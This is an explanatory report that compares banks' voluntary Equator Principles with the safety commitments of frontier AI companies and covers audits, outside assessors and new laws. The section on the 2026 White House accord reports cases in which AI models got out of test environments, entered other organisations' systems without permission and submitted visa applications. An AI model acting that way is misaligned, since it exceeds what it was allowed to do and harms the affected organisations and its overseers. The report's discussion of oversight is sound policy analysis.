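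The Net-Zero Banking Alliance also lost a bank that wanted stricter rules. The Dutch ethical bank Triodos left in protest when the alliance gave members more freedom in how they met their climate goals, according to Holder's *Triodos Bank exits group in protest at weakening of 1.5C guidelines*. Even with the looser rules, the alliance stopped operating on 3 October 2025, after its remaining members agreed that it should no longer have members. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that its guidance on setting targets will stay public.

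The Equator Principles lost a much smaller share of their members. One likely reason is that they require less. A net-zero pledge implies that a bank will eventually lend less to coal and oil companies, whereas a signatory of the Principles can finance any industry. Project lenders also have their own reasons to check whether villagers will blockade a mine. BankTrack's 2024 annual report, however, dates the "unravelling" of banks' voluntary commitments to the departures from the Principles that spring, months before banks rushed to leave the alliance.

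### What the departed banks have done since

All four American banks that left the Principles in March 2024 had also left the alliance by early 2025. The Principles' new legal structure cannot explain the second exit, which strengthens the political explanation for the first. The second exit also makes the banks' promises about in-house standards a little harder to rely on. A bank can change its own policy without asking anybody, and Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported in October that leading banks were weakening climate policies and in some cases withdrawing them. This general trend does not show that any of the four has relaxed its checks on dams or pipelines.

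There is no good public evidence on whether banks that left have changed their conduct. They no longer have to report to the scheme each year, so outsiders lose sight of the number of deals, the grades and the project names. They also no longer have to undergo a bank review. These were weak checks, but an in-house standard does not replace them unless the bank volunteers the same information. When a departed bank lends alongside signatories, the loan should still carry the usual conditions, so any change in conduct would show up mainly in deals with no signatory in the syndicate.

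The four banks that left are the same four that Amiram and colleagues studied when they joined. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of leaving, by comparing the environmental clauses in these banks' contracts before and after March 2024 with those in contracts from banks whose status did not change. If the clauses became rarer, that would suggest that membership had been maintaining the standard. If nothing changed, either the banks kept the habit after leaving or something other than signing had produced it.

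### Nordea, the newcomers and the current count

Nordea, a large Nordic bank based in Finland, followed the American banks out in April 2026 after more than 18 years. It said that outside commitments had set the standard for banks when it joined in 2007, and that it now had its own mature procedures, which it would keep applying strictly to project finance. This argument, which is close to JPMorgan's, explains why Nordea no longer needs the scheme's training, but not why it would give up a cheap membership whose rules it says it will go on meeting. Nordea may want to save the staff time that signatories spend preparing reports and bank reviews, or it may want the freedom to depart from the Principles later.

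Other institutions still want the label. Germany's Commerzbank, the Turkish bank Garanti BBVA, the French export credit agency Bpifrance Assurance Export and Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung all joined in 2025. Commerzbank now requires a specialist office to confirm that a project meets the Principles before it signs any Category A or B loan, according to Equator Principles. Bank of Kaohsiung left in early 2026, before its 18-month probation would normally have ended.

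| Date | Signatories | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 138 | Equator Principles Association |
| January 2024 | 140 | FMO |
| June 2025 | 130 | UK Export Finance |
| August 2025 | 130 | Mizuho |
| June 2026 | 126 | BankTrack |

FMO may have rounded its figure, because BankTrack puts the peak at 138. Membership fell by four between August 2025 and June 2026, and the scheme announced no new members in that time. Net Zero Investor names only two exits in 2026, Bank of Kaohsiung and Nordea, so at least two other banks must have left. They may have resigned late in 2025, merged with another bank or lost their membership for not reporting.

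The fall from 138 to 126 is about 9%, but this understates the loss if the departing banks were larger lenders than the average member, as the four American banks surely were. Equator Principles announced its newest member, Sweden's export credit agency EKN, on 24 September 2026. If nobody has left since the summer, there are now 127 members.

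## What AI companies have signed since 2023, and whether they have kept to it

Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have made three main sets of safety promises to governments. They signed voluntarily, as banks do with the Equator Principles, and none of the texts sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three.

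| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Who was behind it | The Biden administration | The British and South Korean governments | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US officials |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
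| Main promise | Test models before release, protect them from theft and report on them publicly | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks cannot be kept within its limits | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who checks | Nobody | The company, which decides whether to involve outsiders | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board |
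| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight promises in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They would reward outsiders who found weaknesses, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They would also study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

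In July the companies limited these promises to models more powerful than anything then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without promising anything about its next model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies, which averaged 53%. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each worded directly from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

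| Company | First signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
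| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

Adobe's figure is probably a misprint, because the study's averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.

The scores also varied widely between promises. The table gives the best-kept promise, the two worst-kept and one in between. The average for the one in between is the sum of the study's four figures for it.

| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
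| Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, many of them because they make no audio or images |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |

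Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. All the companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. None kept the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal security details that could help thieves. Still, for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to get the point, so the 11 companies with zeros could probably have disclosed something.

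The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for any real step towards a promise, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study can't show whether signing changed companies' behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the promises, much as Wright found for early signatories of the Equator Principles. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest, but they are also the largest developers and have the most staff to write reports.

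Nobody has withdrawn the 2023 commitments. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, but the companies had made their commitments separately and intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

In May 2024 sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included the main American developers, China's Zhipu, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

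Each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A framework sets out which risks the company considers intolerable, how it will tell when a model is close to posing them, and what it will do then. For example, a company might decide that it cannot accept a model able to guide an amateur through making a deadly virus unless its filters reliably block such requests. If tests showed that the model had this ability and the filters kept failing, the company would have to stop. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

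The promise to stop could cost a company more than any other in the three sets, but the company has a lot of control over when it applies. It sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models. The signatories also noted that their approaches, including their approach to stopping, may change as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

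Ten of the 16 original signatories met the deadline in some form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Two of them, Nvidia and Magic, signed after the Seoul summit. The other ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The six original signatories not listed are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August 2025.

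Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each point from the other frameworks would have reached 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a number for the risk they would accept, or named the abilities that would make them pause development. The scores measure the documents against demanding standards, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise.

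A wider scorecard gives similar results. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades from a panel of experts for eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. The institute chose the questions and campaigns for stricter rules than the companies want, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

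A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first safety document on it some weeks later. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing after a release, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had broken them.

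### Limits that depend on what rivals do

Several companies had already left themselves room to relax their limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024.

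The reasoning behind such a clause is that one company's caution protects nobody if the public can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. That may be true of a particular ability, such as advice on making a virus, once a rival's model offers it. But if every company has one, a single careless release can let them all loosen their limits at once. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it gains from finding that they are not, so it has the usual incentive to free-ride.

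Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, a new version dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

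It is debatable whether this broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and a company that allows itself to continue because its rivals do has weakened that promise. But the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain why in public, and Anthropic did so. A promise that a company can rewrite this way gives outsiders little to rely on, even if the company's reasons are sincere.

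Anthropic lost some goodwill over the change. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. According to the center's newsletter, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic had not promised this delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before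 using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable.

Supporters can fairly say this was a real sacrifice that no rule required, but its effect on the wider race looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and other companies have not promised to wait. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

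OpenAI has made similar choices without a rule. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. The next day, it signed its third set of promises, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported the halt and Altman's remark.

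### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

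Zuckerberg, whose company had to report one of these incidents, came up with the text of the Trump AI accord. He discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before, then sent round a draft. Huang gathered support for it, and two people who knew about the meeting said that he and administration officials helped shape the wording. This account comes from *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico.

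The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. More than 30 people were at the lunch, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

In fewer than 400 words, the signatories agreed to put four layers of control in place.

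| Layer | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models do not break into other systems "in unintended ways" |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
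| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes the problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Rugaber and colleagues point out that several had already taken some of these steps or promised to.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord contains no promise to stop. A company with all four layers in place could find that a model was dangerous, report it to the board and release the model anyway without breaking the reported terms. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, by giving an outside auditor the job of checking. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, who reports to the company's own board.

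The original text had no timetable, but on 3 December 2026 the White House published dates it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing the audits.

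The accord's term "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to include the testing groups some companies already work with. Those companies may be able to meet the audit deadline without changing much. Of the five steps, the companies have to announce only the roadmap, so outsiders may not learn who the auditors are unless the companies or the White House name them.

The government keeps some watch over the companies. Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.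 The task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

It is not clear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies' pledges remain voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely advertised a clean audit, but the case would be for deception, not for breaking the accord.

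Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that an audit will not stop incidents like the recent ones, and asked who would punish companies that fail to comply. But he thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation are growing. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law, and Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. If Barbry is right, the accord's force depends on companies believing that a law might follow, but Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

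### What outside assessors can see and publish

Some companies had let outsiders examine them before the accord, and these reviews are the best evidence so far of what an audit might achieve. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR reviewed this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

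METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training, so the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

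A sceptical reader of Anthropic's own report might have guessed that it was too confident, but only someone with access to the confidential examples could say that the monitoring looked worse from inside. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company, so the access was more than a gesture.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

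OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A company's power to redact can keep important evidence from the public. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI now helps with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

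That reason may well be sound, since a safety review shouldn't publish methods for faster progress. But nobody outside can check the reasoning, so the public has to rely on METR's word. The same problem will arise with any audit whose most important findings are also the most useful to competitors. A government reviewer cleared to read the full version would help, as long as the company could not decide what that reviewer sees.

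METR and the other assessors have less power than bank examiners. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers that a bank cannot refuse, while the assessors examine companies that invited them, and no public authority has to act on what they find. There are also few assessors, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. That should help it compare the two, but it also makes much of the outside checking depend on one organisation.

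### Which promises have become law

Governments have made the promise to publish a safety framework legally binding in several places. The companies still write most of the content.

| Law | What large developers must do | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
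| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | US$1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | US$1 million, or US$3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |

The European code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which is compulsory. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test its riskiest models. It also promises not to proceed with a model unless it judges the serious risks acceptable by its own criteria. Part of the Seoul promise to stop therefore still applies in Europe, including for Anthropic, which signed the code along with OpenAI, Google,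 Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

California's law applies to developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it lets the state's attorney general take a company to court for breaking its own framework. But the company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's change of February 2026 would probably be lawful under this rule. The law does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would have to learn of a breach from an incident report, a whistleblower or the press.

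The fines are also small compared with the money involved. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than US$2 trillion, according to Basu, so a fine of US$1 million would hardly affect its decisions, though a court case and the publicity around it might. The maximum European fine, however, is large enough to hurt any company.

The US federal government has relied on promises. An executive order of June 2026 lets security agencies see the models with the strongest hacking abilities before release, but only if the developer agrees. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. The administration also opposes rules that differ from state to state. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence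 Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against what it calls the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws remain in place unless Congress or a court overrides them.

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

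| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

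The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the companies have already tried. Its evaluators would do much the same work as METR's staff at Anthropic, except that the company could not choose them or ask them to leave. The act would also give the government a version of the power to pause that Anthropic gave up using on its own. The limits could apply to every developer, so a company that slowed down would have less reason to fear that its rivals would overtake it.

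However, most of the proposal's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028.

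## Which lessons carry over from banks to AI companies?

Congress has passed none of its proposals, so for now the promises of American AI companies depend largely on the same pressures as the Equator Principles: the signatories' reputations, their critics and the chance that a law will follow. The banks' experience is only a partial guide, though, because the two situations differ in several important ways.

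### What each view of the Principles implies for AI

Supporters of the Principles would advise AI companies to agree on one text and let reluctant companies sign it on easy terms, because critics can more easily hold a company to commitments it has signed. They would then expect good practice to spread from the leaders. Ball (2025) similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the safety measures frontier companies adopt are likely to become a benchmark for others, because those companies lead the industry in resources and market share.

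Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how this could happen through lawsuits. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test whether their models can help someone make viruses, a developer that skips the test could lose a lawsuit even if it never signed a commitment.

Campaigners would judge the AI promises by what the companies build and release, not by whether they set up the accord's four layers of control on time. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which said in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and officially removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition. On this view, companies need limits they can't rewrite alone, and somebody outside the company should hear complaints that the company has broken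 them.

People who favour sanctions or law would expect competition to weaken the promises. The research institute RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, and wrote that competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a regulator to set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that companies publish. Under its plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), these standards could never be lowered, so companies could not all loosen a limit because one rival had.

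California's law is weaker because each company writes the framework it has to follow. Anthropic uses one document to comply with this law and keeps its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. The state can presumably enforce the compliance document, but not a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

A stronger law would also need tools that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for regulation described the structure in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments.

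### How the two regimes differ

| Feature | Equator Principles | AI commitments | Effect on the AI promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is constrained | A bank sets conditions for its borrower | A company limits itself | Weaker |
| Whose text | The IFC's standards | Mostly each company's own framework | Weaker |
| Number of firms | 126 signatories in mid-2026, and many lenders outside | Between 6 and 20 signatories | Stronger |
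| Visibility of harm | Neighbours can see a flooded valley | Dangerous test results stay inside the company | Weaker |
| Identifiable victims | People living near the project | For the worst harms, nobody in particular beforehand | Weaker |
| Shared loans | One lender can set terms for the whole project | No equivalent so far | Weaker |
| Speed of change | Four versions in 17 years | Nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years | Mixed, mostly weaker |
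| Government backing | No regulator, though some state bodies have signed | Governments backed all three sets, and some have passed laws | Stronger |

The most important difference is probably who bears the cost. If each lender to the invented dam would earn US$2 million for arranging its share of the loan, a bank that refuses loses that amount. An AI company that expects US$500 million a month from a new model would lose US$1.5 billion by holding it back for three months, and might permanently lose customers to rivals. Anthropic has told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

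Self-restraint has one advantage, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it at any time, while a bank's leverage falls with every payment it makes. The company loses this power if it publishes the model's weights, much as the dam's lenders lose most of their leverage after the tenth payment.

The banks also had a text that they could not change. A campaigner can compare a resettlement plan with the IFC's standard on resettlement, whereas a critic of an AI company usually has to compare its conduct with the company's own text. This is partly because AI companies had no existing standard to borrow. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than the results of a clinical trial or an airworthiness standard. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may produce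 a common text, but they would be writing it for themselves.

Because there are few AI companies, each bears more of the damage it does to the industry's name, which weakens the temptation to shirk but doesn't remove it. In the ten-bank example, a bank that shirks alone gains £800,000 a year because the other nine bear most of the £2 million of damage it does to the label. With six members, the shirker would still gain about £667,000, and the gain would disappear only with two.

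AI companies do seem to share a reputation in this way. Anthropic warned investors that a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could affect it even if its own models did no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Ball adds that a small industry is easier for the law to oversee without a large increase in the state's capacity. But each departure from a small group matters more. A company that leaves the six-member accord may be the one with the most dangerous model, whereas one of 126 banks can leave without much effect.

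Outsiders will find it harder to see harm coming from AI than from a pipeline. The Standing Rock Sioux knew where the pipeline would run, so they could sue, protest and meet ING before the oil flowed. Nobody can identify the future victims of a virus that a model helped somebody make, and the warning signs may be test results that only the developer has seen. Smaller harms are different because the victims can know who they are and go to court. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic agreed to a US$1.5 billion settlement with copyright claimants, which its insurance did not fully pay for.

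A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. The Dakota Access dispute also led to new rules for the banks. An industry that improves its rules only after something goes wrong needs its first failures to be small, but Wildeford argues that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, while the banks still use IFC standards from 2012. But it also gives the company more chances to loosen a limit, and it makes slow reporting nearly useless. A deal can take almost 18 months to appear in a bank's report, and Anthropic revised its policy seven times in the 18 months to July 2026.

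AI companies have also accepted outside scrutiny sooner. METR's staff got employee-like access to Anthropic in October 2026, a little over three years after the first White House commitments, while the banks took about two decades to require regular bank reviews. Perhaps the AI companies moved faster because they learned from older industries, or because governments and their own employees were more worried. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, so even this earlier scrutiny may come too late.

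Government backing is the clearest advantage of the AI promises. No government asked the ten founding banks to sign, whereas the White House arranged the 2023 commitments and hosted the signing of the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. OpenAI describes the 2023 commitments as building blocks for a federal framework. Wildeford thinks it is normal for voluntary commitments to lead to law, since airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made many of them compulsory. This advantage would shrink if the government decided that the promises made a law unnecessary.

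### Who could do for AI what syndicates did for lending

To play the role of a careful lender in a syndicate, someone would have to supply something that AI developers cannot easily get elsewhere and be willing to withhold it.

The Principles already apply to the data centres in which companies train and run their models. Equator Principles (2026) issued guidance on them in May, written by the engineering firm Arup, and announced it on 15 June. The guidance explains how to apply the existing rules and adds no new ones. It says banks should ask about electricity, water, noise, waste and public opposition, and about substations or gas plants built to serve the site. A data centre is likely to be Category A if, for example, it uses a lot of cooling water in a dry region or burns fossil fuel on site for its main power supply. The guidance also warns that even a Designated Country's laws may not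 cover all the risks of a large data centre, and recommends that banks pay particular attention to whether the IFC's standards could help.

The guidance on data centres covers the building and hardly touches the models inside it. It mentions risks to privacy and freedom of expression, but leaves each bank to judge a data centre's intended purpose against its own list of excluded or sensitive industries. So a signatory could finance a site for training a dangerous model and still comply fully with the Principles. The bank would also find it hard to set conditions for the AI company, which may only be a tenant, because the bank's contract is with the borrower. The guidance describes this problem for electricity, which the tenant's computers consume outside the borrower's control. A bank could ask the borrower to rent only to companies with a published safety framework, but the signatories'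 competition policy would prevent banks from agreeing to require this jointly.

Cloud providers are closer to the models, because training a frontier model takes months on thousands of chips that few companies can supply. But the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models or have invested in the developers they host. A provider that cut off a developer might lose a major customer or damage its own investment, whereas a bank that declines to finance a dam can lend to another project.

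Researchers have studied insurers more. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that don't follow certain practices. Insurance can also make matters worse, because a company that will not pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it (moral hazard), and insurers sometimes underprice policies to win customers. Trout concludes that insurance would work best for AI if one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers themselves, covered a few large companies against catastrophes. He thinks this is unlikely unless a law requires it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

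The insurance market is some way from this. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly covered some losses, excluded others, and left coverage of a third group unclear under older policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to bring insurers back. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell AI cover, would not insure generative AI developers and promised customers no invasive audits, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A lending syndicate would have asked for an independent consultant. Anthropic says that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise.

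Large customers could ask to see audit results before they buy, and they can make a developer pay for failures. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses without limit. But a hospital or a bank mainly wants to know whether a model will leak its records or give wrong answers. It has little reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would harm everybody, just as a lender has little reason to protect villagers who cannot delay repayment.

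Governments have a reason to set safety conditions when they buy AI models, since they would have to deal with a pandemic if a model contributed to one. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that had not published its auditor's findings. This would improve the models that everyone else uses, much as one bank's loan terms improve the whole dam, and it is the closest equivalent to a lending syndicate. But an army or intelligence agency might want a model with fewer limits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business, so a public buyer can also put pressure on a developer.

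### Aviation and nuclear power as a rival comparison

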